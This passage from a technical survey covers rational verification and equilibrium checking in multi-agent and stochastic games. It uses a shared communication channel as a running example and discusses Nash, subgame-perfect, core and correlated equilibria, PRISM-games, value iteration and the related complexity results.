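A GR(1) goal, such as the channel's GF s1, can be tracked with two counters instead of a large automaton. One counter follows the list of assumptions and the other the list of guarantees, and each advances when the next item on its list has happened. Computing the punishing states then takes polynomial time. The remaining complexity comes from φ. If every agent has a goal that is always true, every run is the outcome of an equilibrium and E-Nash becomes ordinary LTL model checking, so E-Nash is PSPACE-hard. If φ is also a GR(1) formula, this source of complexity disappears too, and only the number of agents still causes exponential growth.

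Safety goals are easier for a different reason. Suppose each agent in an iterated Boolean game wants some condition on the variables to hold in every round. Since every round offers the same choices, the others can punish an agent exactly when they can set their variables so that its condition is false whatever it chooses. Checking this involves only a single round, and E-Nash for these goals is PSPACE-complete.

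### Goals that come in degrees

An agent with a mean-payoff goal wants the highest possible long-run average of the weights along the run. Such an agent neither succeeds nor fails outright, so the punishment argument needs a threshold. For each agent i and state s, let punᵢ(s) be the most that i can obtain from s when all the others act against it. A run that ends in a loop is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when each agent i has a threshold zᵢ such that

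- every state s that i can reach by departing from the run at some step has punᵢ(s) ≤ zᵢ, and
- the run itself pays i at least zᵢ.

The algorithm guesses the thresholds, removes the states and joint actions that violate the first condition, and searches the rest for a suitable run. If φ is a GR(1) formula, the search can be done with linear programming. Each edge has one variable, which represents how often the run's loop uses that edge. The constraints are that the loop leaves each state as often as it enters it, gives every agent a payoff that meets its threshold, and visits the states that φ requires.

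In the channel example, let each agent's weight be 1 in a step where its message gets through and 0 otherwise. Under the original rules, each agent can hold the other to an average of 0, so all thresholds can be 0 and every such run is again possible in equilibrium. When agent 1 has priority, it can guarantee itself an average of 1 by always sending. Every equilibrium then gives agent 1 an average of 1 and agent 2 an average of 0, so turn-taking is no longer stable. With the goal GF s1, agent 1 had no reason to deviate from turn-taking, because succeeding in half of the steps was enough to satisfy the goal. The result of rational verification can therefore depend on whether the modeller describes an agent as wanting to succeed infinitely often or as often as possible.

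*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) examines turn-based games in which one agent, the leader, follows a known strategy and the others respond rationally. The question is whether the leader's goal holds in every equilibrium among the others. If the goals are given as parity conditions, the computationally demanding translation from LTL is unnecessary. Membership then takes polynomial time, and the question about all equilibria is coNP-complete, so every "no" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. With energy goals, in which each agent must keep a stock such as fuel from ever falling below zero, the question about all equilibria is undecidable. The stocks can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many situations to examine.

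Partial observation also makes the problem undecidable if there are three or more agents with perfect recall. When one of them deviates, the others may have to punish it as a team whose members see different things, which is the same situation that makes ATL undecidable. With two agents, only one punishes a deviation, and an algorithm can track what that agent considers possible. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that, even with complete information, E-Nash is undecidable in general for stochastic games whose players maximise the probability of achieving their LTL goals.

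## Which notion of rational behaviour to assume

The results of rational verification depend on how one defines rational behaviour. Most researchers use Nash equilibrium. Under this definition, both agents on the shared channel may send forever, even though all their messages collide. Critics object that Nash equilibrium permits empty threats, ignores coordinated deviations by groups, may not exist, and assumes agents know too much. Each objection has led to other definitions, which change what a positive answer guarantees.

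### Empty threats

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the threatening agent would regret carrying out. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022) gives a small example. Agent 1 either ends the game or passes the move to agent 2, who then chooses d or e. Both agents get 1 if the game reaches d and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, agent 1 passes and agent 2 chooses d. In another, agent 1 ends the game because agent 2 plans to choose e, so passing would gain agent 1 nothing. Neither agent could gain by changing strategy alone, but if agent 1 did pass, agent 2 would get more by choosing d than by choosing e.

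A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that the profile never produces. This excludes agent 2's plan to choose e, because agent 2 does better with d once agent 1 has passed.

For the channel, the profile in which both agents always send is subgame perfect. Whatever has happened so far, each agent's opponent will send in every future step, so the agent cannot get another message through and loses nothing by continuing to send. The threat to send forever, which makes every run of the channel the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, is therefore credible, because the punishment is itself an equilibrium if both agents send forever after any departure. Replacing Nash equilibrium with subgame perfect equilibrium changes none of the verification results for the channel.

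Subgame-perfect equilibrium, the stricter notion, is often no harder to check than Nash equilibrium. In turn-based games with parity goals, Brice and colleagues obtain the same complexity for both notions, whether the task is to test given strategies or to check a claim about all equilibria. To test given strategies, their algorithm compares two runs, one where every agent follows the strategies and one where a single agent deviates, and looks for a case where the deviator does better. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the search may start after any history. If each agent instead wants to reach a target as quickly as possible, checking a claim about all equilibria is coNP-complete for Nash equilibria but PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect ones.

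### Agents that act together

When both agents always send, neither can escape the collisions alone, but they could agree to take turns. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, extend rational verification to agents that can make binding agreements. They use the core, a standard concept from cooperative game theory. A coalition has a beneficial deviation from a strategy profile if

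- every member fails to achieve its goal under the profile, and
- the members have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals whatever the other agents do.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. A deviation counts as beneficial only if it benefits the coalition whatever the other agents do, because they may well change their behaviour when the coalition breaks away.

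The always-colliding profile is not in the core, because both agents fail and can both succeed by taking turns. The profile in which agent 1 always sends and agent 2 always waits is in the core, because only agent 2 fails and it cannot force GF s2 on its own. A profile on the channel is in the core exactly when at least one agent achieves its goal, so GF s1 ∨ GF s2 holds throughout the core, although it fails in some Nash equilibria. "Collisions eventually cease" is still not guaranteed, since some profiles in the core produce runs that alternate forever between s1 and c.

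The core also contains profiles that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose agent 1 sends in every second step and agent 2 always waits. This profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 2 could succeed by sending in the other steps. The profile is in the core, because agent 1 could respond by sending in those steps too.

With LTL goals, the core is never empty. One can find a member by starting with any profile and, whenever some coalition has a beneficial deviation, having its members adopt it permanently. They then achieve their goals whatever the other agents do, so any later deviation must come from agents outside this group. The group grows each round, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are agents.

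ATL* can express that φ holds somewhere in the core. The formula runs through the possible sets of winners, and for W = {1} on the channel it reads

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(φ ∧ γ₁ ∧ ¬γ₂) ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩γ₂.

Some run satisfies φ and only agent 1's goal, and agent 2 cannot force its own goal. For two or more agents, checking whether a property holds for some or all strategy profiles in the core is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria. Checking whether a given profile is in the core is also 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas checking whether it is a Nash equilibrium needs only polynomial memory. The core check is harder because a deviating coalition has to succeed against every response by the other agents, so the checker must solve a game. In the Nash check, the other agents' strategies are fixed, and the checker only has to examine the runs they allow.

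One can object that the core, too, relies on empty threats. In another example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two agents each choose a or b once. Agent 1 succeeds if both choose a, and agent 2 succeeds if agent 1 chooses a and agent 2 chooses b. If agent 1 chooses b, both fail. The profile in which both choose a is in the core only because agent 1 could answer agent 2's switch to b by also choosing b, which would not help agent 1. The strong core only counts a deviation if it works both when the other agents carry on as before and against every response that keeps the original winners winning. This excludes the profile, but the strong core can be empty with four or more agents, and the best known algorithm for checking properties in it takes triply exponential time.

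### Agents willing to harm others

An agent that has achieved its goal cannot gain by deviating, so Nash equilibrium assumes that it won't. A malicious agent might deviate anyway to hurt a competitor. Suppose agent 1 sends in every state except s1 and agent 2 sends only in s1, so they take turns. If agent 1 starts sending in every state, the channel alternates between s1 and c. Agent 1 still succeeds, but agent 2 never gets another message through.

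*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) introduces strong secure equilibria to exclude such behaviour in exchange protocols. A coalition has a harmful deviation if its members can change their strategies so that somebody outside the coalition is worse off and no member is, while the outsiders keep their strategies. A strong secure equilibrium is a profile without harmful deviations. Turn-taking becomes a strong secure equilibrium if both agents also threaten to send forever as soon as the other departs from the schedule, because an attacker would then ruin its own goal too.

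The definitions classify four profiles on the channel as follows:

| Profile | Nash | Subgame perfect | In the core | Strong secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns, no threats | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Take turns, with threats | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 1 always sends, agent 2 always waits | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both always send | yes | yes | no | yes |

In the third profile, agent 2 has nothing to lose and can make agent 1 fail by sending. The last profile is strong secure only because both agents have already failed, so nobody can make either of them worse off. Brice and colleagues therefore also require that a safe protocol leave no participant wronged when everybody follows it. According to Brice, deciding whether a game with parity goals has a strong secure equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is PSPACE-complete.

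### When no behaviour counts as rational

Since every claim about all equilibria is true when there are none, a system can pass verification because it leaves the other agents without any rational response. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". In his example, Alice and Bob take turns, starting with Alice, and whoever has the move can stop the game or pass. Their long-run average payoffs are:

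| | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 1 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 3 |

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, somebody would have to stop eventually, because Alice prefers stopping to passing forever. From any point where Bob has the move, he would have to be the one who stops, since he gets 2 by stopping but only 1 if Alice stops. Alice could then count on getting 2 by passing, so she would never stop. But if Alice never stops, Bob does better by never stopping either, which contradicts the requirement that somebody stop.

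If we add a third player, the leader, who has no moves and always receives 0, we get the game mentioned earlier. A verifier certifies that the leader in this game gets more than 1.

The algorithm of Brice and colleagues detects this by giving each state a requirement, which is the lowest payoff at which the agent who moves there will not deviate from a run. It starts with the values that characterise Nash equilibria, which are what each agent can secure if all others act against it. These are 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob. The algorithm then recalculates what each agent can secure when the others may punish it only with runs that meet everyone's requirements. Alice's requirement rises to 2, because Bob will stop rather than accept less than 2. Bob's then rises to 3, because Alice will no longer stop for 1. No run gives Alice at least 2 and Bob at least 3, so there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium.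 In general, the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria are the runs that meet the requirements once these stop rising. With mean payoffs, the requirements may keep rising forever, so the algorithm computes their final values from a geometric description.

Testing for non-emptiness gives a warning, but does not determine what the leader can expect. Brice addresses this by considering the responses that come closest to being rational. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, after any history. For Alice and Bob, the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists is 1. If both always stop, for instance, Alice could gain 1 by passing, and Bob could gain nothing. The leader gets 0 in all equilibria with ε = 1, so the verifier now rejects the claim.

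The repair raises the complexity of the problem for mean-payoff games from coNP-complete to Δ₂P-complete. An NP algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists for a given ε. A binary search calls this algorithm repeatedly to find the smallest ε for which an equilibrium exists, and one further call checks the property. The repair changes nothing in games where equilibria always exist. This is the case for Nash equilibria in turn-based mean-payoff games, and for both kinds of equilibrium in turn-based games with parity, energy or discounted-sum goals (discounted sums give less weight to later rewards).

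When agents move simultaneously, however, a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies may not exist. Suppose agent 1 wants the channel's next state to be idle or c, and agent 2 wants it to be s1 or s2. Whatever they do, one of them fails and could have succeeded by switching its action. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists is 1. Every strategy profile then qualifies, so verification reduces to ordinary model checking.

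### Not knowing the others' strategies

In *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024) object that Nash equilibrium assumes each agent knows exactly which strategies the others will use. They instead assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that all agents are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. Their model consists of possible worlds, each with its own strategy profile, and specifies which worlds each agent cannot tell apart. An agent is rational if no other strategy would be better for it, given the worlds it considers possible.

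The game of matching actions on the channel has no Nash equilibrium, but it does have a model of this kind. The model has four worlds, one for each combination of first actions, and each agent knows its own action but not the other's. Agent 1 gets what it wants by sending if agent 2 sends and by waiting if agent 2 waits, so neither action is better in both of the worlds it considers possible. The same is true of agent 2. Both agents are therefore rational in all four worlds, which makes their rationality common knowledge. A verifier using this model would correctly report that either agent may succeed, whereas under Nash equilibrium every claim would pass vacuously.

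Every Nash equilibrium is compatible with common knowledge of rationality, as a model with one world shows. If both definitions allow the same strategies, a property that holds under common knowledge of rationality therefore holds in all Nash equilibria. Common knowledge of rationality is then the weaker assumption, so verifying a property under it gives a stronger guarantee than verifying it only for Nash equilibria.

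Checking a property under common knowledge of rationality may also take much more computation than checking it under Nash equilibrium. Nakanishi and colleagues study memoryless strategies and goals that depend only on which states recur forever. For Nash equilibria, the problem is complete for Π₂P, a class of questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?", where x and y are short and easy to check together. Here the question is whether, for every profile that violates the property, some agent has a profitable deviation. For common knowledge of rationality, the known upper bound is exponentially higher, and the exact complexity is open. If the number of worlds can grow only polynomially with the size of the game, the problem is in Π₂P.

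### Agents with limited abilities

All these definitions assume that agents can find and carry out good strategies. Less capable agents can be modelled by restricting their strategies, for example to memoryless ones or to the short rule lists of natural strategies. This rules out both complicated plans and complicated deviations, so it can create equilibria as well as destroy them. Suppose a single robot repeatedly chooses between a left and a right loading bay, returns to the same state after each visit, and wants to serve both infinitely often. A memoryless robot always goes to the same bay, so it fails, but it is still in equilibrium because no other memoryless strategy does better. With one bit of memory, it could alternate, and every equilibrium would satisfy its goal. A designer who underestimates the agents' memory can therefore get a false positive or a false negative from verification.

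An ε-equilibrium can represent agents that ignore small improvements. On the channel with priority and mean-payoff goals, agent 1 gets an average of 1 and agent 2 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium. If the agents ignore gains of up to 0.1, agent 1 gets at least 0.9 and agent 2 gets at most 0.1, so the prediction for this game changes only slightly. For goals that either hold or fail, an ε below 1 makes no difference.

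Neither approach captures agents that make systematic mistakes, such as eBay bidders who raise their offer each time somebody outbids them. A modeller who knows the habit can fix it as that agent's strategy and look for equilibria among the remaining agents, as Brice and his co-authors do with the leader.

Another departure from the standard assumptions is to vary the agents' attitudes to risk. In games that involve chance, it is undecidable whether there is a Nash equilibrium with expected payoffs in a given range. Brice shows that the corresponding problem becomes NP-complete if all agents are extremely risk-averse, and easier still if all are extremely risk-seeking.

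### Equivalent models with different equilibria

Even with a fixed definition of rationality, the answer can depend on how the model is written. Bisimilar models, in which the same joint actions lead to matching states, satisfy the same LTL and ATL* formulas, so model checkers routinely save time by merging states that behave identically. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) shows that this merging can change whether a Nash equilibrium exists when strategies depend on the history of states, as they usually do. In the paper's example, a three-agent game has an equilibrium, but merging two identical parts of the game leaves it with none.

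A simpler case shows how an equilibrium can disappear. Agents 1 and 2 each decide whether to call a referee, agent 3. If neither calls, the game ends without a prize. If at least one calls, the referee must award a prize to agent 1 or agent 2. Both want the prize, and the referee wants no prize to be awarded. Suppose the model has one state for when agent 1 has called, with or without agent 2, and another for when only agent 2 has called. Then there is an equilibrium in which nobody calls, because the referee would give the prize to agent 2 in the first state and to agent 1 in the second.

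The two states have the same label and offer the same continuations, so a tool might merge them. The referee then has to name one winner for the merged state, and that agent gains by calling, so no equilibrium without a call remains. The merged state no longer records who deviated, which the referee needs to know to punish the right agent.

This also matters when designing systems from separate components. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that replacing a component with a behaviourally equivalent one can change which properties hold in equilibrium. Subgame-perfect equilibrium has the same problem.

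One solution is to let strategies depend on the agents' past actions, as EVE does. Bisimilar models allow the same sequences of actions, so they have the same strategies and equilibria. Letting strategies depend only on the labels seen so far also works, for the same reason. In the referee's game, however, the equilibrium without a call exists in both models if the referee sees actions and therefore knows who called, but in neither if the referee sees only labels. Before simplifying a model, one therefore has to decide what the real agents can observe.

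Merging is safe with ordinary strategies in some two-player games and in iterated Boolean games, where each state shows what every agent has just chosen. It is also safe for properties of the core, because ATL* can express them. Gutierrez and his co-authors believe that ATL* cannot express properties of the strong core, for which they had to use Strategy Logic.

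## Chance, payoffs and probabilistic guarantees

Messages get lost, wheels slip, and many network protocols make devices wait a random time before retrying. In such systems a coalition can seldom force an outcome with certainty, so it is more useful to know how likely the coalition can make the outcome, or how much it can expect to gain.

### Stochastic games and rPATL

A stochastic game is a concurrent game structure in which the current state and the joint action determine a probability for each possible next state. Strategies may also be randomised. A strategy profile then determines the probability that each temporal property holds, rather than a single run.

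The logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) adds numbers to ATL:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] means that coalition A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least q, whatever the other agents do.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩R≥x[ρ] means that A can ensure an expected reward of at least x. The modeller attaches rewards to states and actions, and ρ specifies whether to count them at step k, over the first k steps, or until the run reaches a certain state.

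Writing "=?" in place of the bound asks for the best number that A can ensure.

The probability q applies to the whole run. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead attaches probabilities to single steps. Its logic can express that a coalition keeps the system in a safe region with probability at least 0.9 at each step, which PATL, the predecessor of rPATL, cannot express. Even with this guarantee, the probability of staying safe throughout ten steps could be as low as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

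### What a coin toss gains

On the shared channel, agent 1 cannot force the next state to be idle or c, because this requires both agents to take the same action. If agent 1 sends with probability 1/2, the two actions match with probability 1/2 whatever agent 2 does, so the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1/2[X(idle ∨ c)] is true. Agent 1 cannot guarantee a higher probability, because agent 2 can also send with probability 1/2.

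The value of the game for agent 1 is 1/2. This is the highest probability of its preferred outcome that agent 1 can ensure, and also the lowest to which agent 2 can limit it. These two probabilities are equal by the minimax theorem. Neither agent can force its preferred outcome in this game with a deterministic strategy, but when strategies can be randomised, a value of 1/2 for one agent means that the other can ensure the opposite outcome with probability 1/2.

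Randomising does not help agent 1 get a message through, since agent 2 can still send in every step, but it does help if sending uses up energy. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) describes a wireless channel whose two users have enough energy for one transmission each. Suppose a collision destroys both messages. Agent 2 can then block the channel only once, and agent 1 can make its transmission hard to predict by sending with a small probability ε in each step. If agent 2 uses up its energy first, agent 1 can send safely afterwards. The risk of a collision is at most ε, so agent 1 succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

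However, no strategy ensures success with probability 1, because agent 2 could send in the first step in which agent 1's strategy gives sending a positive probability. The value of the game is 1, but agent 1 can only approach it. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) illustrates the same effect with someone who wants to run home past an opponent holding a single snowball. The opponent has an optimal strategy in every game of this kind, but the agent trying to reach the goal may have only strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal.

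### A small linear program in each state

PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, checks rPATL formulas on stochastic games. Version 3.0 added equilibrium queries and games with simultaneous moves. The PRISM download page lists 3.2.1, first released in January 2024, as the current version.

To find the probability with which a coalition can reach a goal, the tool uses value iteration, a numerical counterpart of the ATL algorithm. It gives the goal states the value 1 and all others the value 0, then updates all values repeatedly. As Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, explain, each update solves a one-step game in each state:

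1. Draw up a table with a row for each joint action of the coalition and a column for each joint action of its opponents. Each entry is the expected value of the next state.
2. Choose probabilities x₁, …, xₗ for the rows, and a number v as large as possible, so that the weighted average of every column is at least v.
3. Make v the new value of the state.

Step 2 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For "idle or c", the table has a 1 where the actions match and a 0 elsewhere. The constraints are x₁ ≥ v, x₂ ≥ v and x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the largest possible v is 1/2.

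In the game with one transmission each, let vₖ be the probability with which agent 1 can get its message through within k steps while both agents still have energy. With one step left, agent 2 can simply send at the same time, so v₁ = 0. With more steps left, the table is:

| | Agent 2 sends | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 waits | 1 | vₖ₋₁ |

Solving it gives vₖ = 1/(2 − vₖ₋₁), so the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, in general, 1 − 1/k.

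If the formula limits the number of steps, the tool performs that many updates and the result is exact. Without a limit, the values only approach the correct answer, so the tool has to stop at an approximation.

### What "approximate" means

Value iteration traditionally stops when an update changes no value by more than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it would stop in the channel game after 101 updates, because 1/100 − 1/101 is just below 0.0001. The result would be about 0.990, but the true value is 1, so the error is almost a hundred times the tolerance. Grobelna and her co-authors point out that, in general, this stopping rule can give arbitrarily imprecise results.

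Apart from rounding, the computed value never exceeds the true value, because after k updates it is what the coalition can achieve within k steps. If the tool reports that a rescue robot can reach its target with probability 0.99, the robot can therefore do at least that well. But if it reports that an intruder can reach a server with probability at most 0.01, the true probability may be higher, so the security claim may be false.

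Bounded value iteration removes the uncertainty by computing an upper bound alongside the lower one and stopping when the two differ by no more than a set tolerance. In the channel game, the upper bound is 1 from the start, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 the computation would take 10,000 updates instead of 101.

The upper bounds may never fall to the true value. Suppose the agents can keep the game in a group of states forever without reaching the goal. If every state in the group starts with the upper bound 1, each can keep this bound merely because its neighbours have it. Researchers had solved this problem for games in which agents take turns, but two published attempts for simultaneous moves failed. One could produce supposed upper bounds that were below the true value, and the other did not always converge. Grobelna and colleagues gave the first correct method for simultaneous moves,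 which breaks such groups down into nested parts and corrects their bounds. The number of updates can still be doubly exponential in the worst case. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) extends bounded value iteration to parity goals, but only for turn-based games.

Tight bounds do not help if the model's probabilities are wrong, and engineers usually estimate these from data. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* therefore replaces exact probabilities with ranges and computes what agents can ensure in the worst case within those ranges. Its implementation extends PRISM-games.

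### How hard values are to compute

To succeed with probability 0.9999 on the channel, agent 1 must send with very small probability in each step. In larger games, near-optimal strategies may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits. This ruled out the usual way of showing that such a problem is in NP, by guessing a strategy and checking it. Researchers later found a compact notation for the strategies, but the known way of checking them relied on a solver for NP problems.

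*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) showed that no such solver is necessary. It considers games between two agents with opposite interests, in which one agent tries either to reach a goal or to maximise a long-run average payoff. Approximating the value of such a game to any required precision is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and in which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed one. If the value is known to be either clearly above or clearly below a threshold, both answers have short evidence that is easy to check, so deciding between them is almost certainly not NP-complete. The result does not yet provide a fast algorithm, and whether a polynomial-time one exists is a long-standing open problem even for turn-based games.

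Deciding whether the value is at least a threshold, with no margin, appears to be harder. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Repeated squaring quickly produces numbers with exponentially many digits, so computing the result directly is not feasible. However, whether the answer to the threshold question is "yes" or "no", it can be expressed as the claim that some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers previously knew this for only one of the two answers, and only when the goal is to reach a state.

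### Equilibria with the highest total

Values describe what a coalition can ensure against opponents who want it to fail. PRISM-games can also compute equilibria among agents with their own objectives. On the channel with one transmission each, the query

⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩max=?(P[F sent₁] + P[F sent₂])

asks for the sum of the agents' success probabilities in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total, which economists call social welfare. The answer is 2: one agent sends, the other waits and then sends, and both succeed for certain. If only two steps are available, worst-case analysis promises each agent a probability of just 1/2.

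The outcome depends on the users' objectives as well as the rules. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors also consider two users who each want to be among the first to get a message through, in a version where colliding messages sometimes survive. In the only welfare-optimal equilibrium, both send immediately despite the risk of a collision. The team also applied the method to robot navigation, communication protocols and power control, and found strategies that outperformed those from earlier techniques.

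The computation again works backwards, but each state now has two tables, one for each side's payoffs, which define a one-step game. The tool looks for all Nash equilibria of this game, using a solver for logical combinations of equations and inequalities. It keeps an equilibrium with the highest total payoff and passes its payoffs to the preceding states.

The backward computation keeps the best equilibrium in every state, so it never uses a bad one as a threat. Suppose two agents play the same game twice. In one equilibrium each gets 3, and in another each gets 1. Each gets 4 if both cooperate, but an agent that betrays the other gets 5. The backward computation selects the equilibrium worth 3 in both rounds, for a total of 12. The agents could reach 14 by cooperating first and then playing the better equilibrium, with the worse one as the punishment for betrayal. An agent that betrayed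 the other would then get 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 4 + 3 = 7. This profile is also subgame perfect, although it does not have the highest total after a betrayal.

For properties without a time limit, researchers do not know whether a Nash equilibrium always exists. The tool therefore looks for ε-subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, whatever state the game is in. It also requires that, with probability 1, the game eventually reaches a point after which no agent's result can change. The channel meets this condition if agents want to transmit once, but not if they want to transmit infinitely often.

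### The best equilibrium may not be the one that happens

A high total in the best equilibrium shows what rational agents could achieve, much like a "yes" to E-Nash, but they may not choose this equilibrium.

*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an investment game. Three players have €10 each and may put none, half or all of it into a common fund, which is multiplied by a factor f and shared equally. If f = 2, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests, although each would earn €10 if all invested everything. If f = 3, each player's profit equals the amount the other two invest. Its own contribution doesn't affect its profit, so every combination of investments is an equilibrium. The total profit across these equilibria ranges from €0 to €60, and the query returns €60.

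The highest total payoff can also be shared unevenly. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three cars at an intersection, where car 2 cannot cross safely at the same time as either of the others. A car gets 5 for crossing safely and −5 for yielding, but if all three yield, each gets −10. In a collision, a car gets −100 if it had the right of way and −1,000 if it should have yielded.

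| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each car can ensure on its own | −9.93 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Nash equilibrium with the highest total | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium with the smallest differences | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Fairest equilibrium with a shared signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other cars act in the worst way for it, a car can do little better than yield almost every time. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, car 2 always yields. In the most equal Nash equilibrium, the payoffs are nearly equal because all three cars wait most of the time, so cars 2 and 3 get no more than they could have guaranteed alone.

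The last row is a correlated equilibrium, in which a random signal gives each agent an instruction and no agent gains by disobeying. Here the signal works like a traffic light that lets car 2 go half the time and cars 1 and 3 go the other half. The result depends on the real system having such a signal and every car receiving it.

Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute. With more than two agents, the search for the best Nash equilibrium goes through every way of choosing which actions each agent uses with positive probability. Ten agents with two actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such combinations, and each leads to a nonlinear problem. The best correlated equilibrium takes a single linear program with one variable for each joint action. Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the following times, in seconds, on randomly generated one-step games:

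| Agents | Actions per agent | Joint actions | Best Nash equilibrium | Best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 598.5 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | over 1,800 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6,561 | over 1,800 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | over 1,800 | 1.2 |

In a full stochastic game, the tool has to solve one such problem in every state at every update, so even a few seconds per problem would be too slow for a model with thousands of states. Linear programming does not remove the exponential growth, because each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

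### Goals that must hold with probability 1

Rational verification of LTL goals remains decidable if agents care only about whether their goals hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, prove that E-Nash and A-Nash are then 2EXPTIME-complete, as they are in games without chance. The same holds for the corresponding questions about the core. Almost-sure success in a finite game depends only on which transitions are possible, so small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the answer.

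In one example, a sender and a receiver have to transfer n blocks of data without a gap. The network loses each block with probability p, and after any loss they must start over. If both keep trying, they will almost surely succeed eventually. But there are also equilibria in which both stay idle, because neither can transfer anything alone. The answer to E-Nash for "the data eventually arrive" is therefore yes, and to A-Nash no.

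An almost-sure guarantee can be of little practical use, because it sets no limit on the waiting time. With a loss rate of one half, the transfer takes 2,046 steps on average for ten blocks and more than two billion for thirty. The approach also treats success with probability 0.99 as failure, so an agent modelled this way would not act to raise its probability of success from 0 to 0.99, though most real agents would.

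### Testing a proposed equilibrium

When agents care about how likely they are to succeed, it can be easier to check whether a given strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium than whether it is a Nash equilibrium, even though subgame perfection is the stricter condition. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies games with a fixed number of steps in which each agent wants to reach certain states. It shows that the first check is in PSPACE and the second is EXPTIME-complete.

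Since a subgame-perfect equilibrium must be stable after every history, the checker can test one action at a time. If no agent can ever gain by changing a single action and then returning to its strategy, longer deviations do not help either. The payoffs needed for these tests all come from the given profile, so the tests do not depend on one another. A parallel algorithm can run them together, and a computer can simulate that algorithm using polynomial memory.

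This shortcut does not work for Nash equilibria. A strategy in a Nash equilibrium may include a poor action after a history that never occurs, so finding an action worth changing does not rule out an equilibrium. The checker has to compute the highest payoff each agent could get by changing its whole strategy, working backwards from the last step because the best action at each step depends on the best actions later. Rajasekaran and Vardi attribute the extra complexity to this sequential computation. The number of steps can be exponential in the size of the input, since a horizon of a million steps can be written in twenty binary digits.

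Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of these games in exponential time. In the worst case, checking that a given strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium is therefore as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Where no algorithm exists

If the number of steps is not fixed and agents maximise their probability of success, the search for equilibria becomes undecidable. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) proves this for E-Nash with only three agents, who take turns and use deterministic strategies. An earlier proof needed nine agents. The new proof translates a two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer, into a game that has a suitable equilibrium exactly when the machine never halts.

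Here chance comes only from the environment. If agents can also randomise and they move simultaneously, it is undecidable in general whether an equilibrium in randomised strategies exists. Probabilistic Strategy Logic, which Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds probabilities to Strategy Logic and can express such equilibria. Its model-checking problem is undecidable for agents with perfect recall but decidable for memoryless agents.

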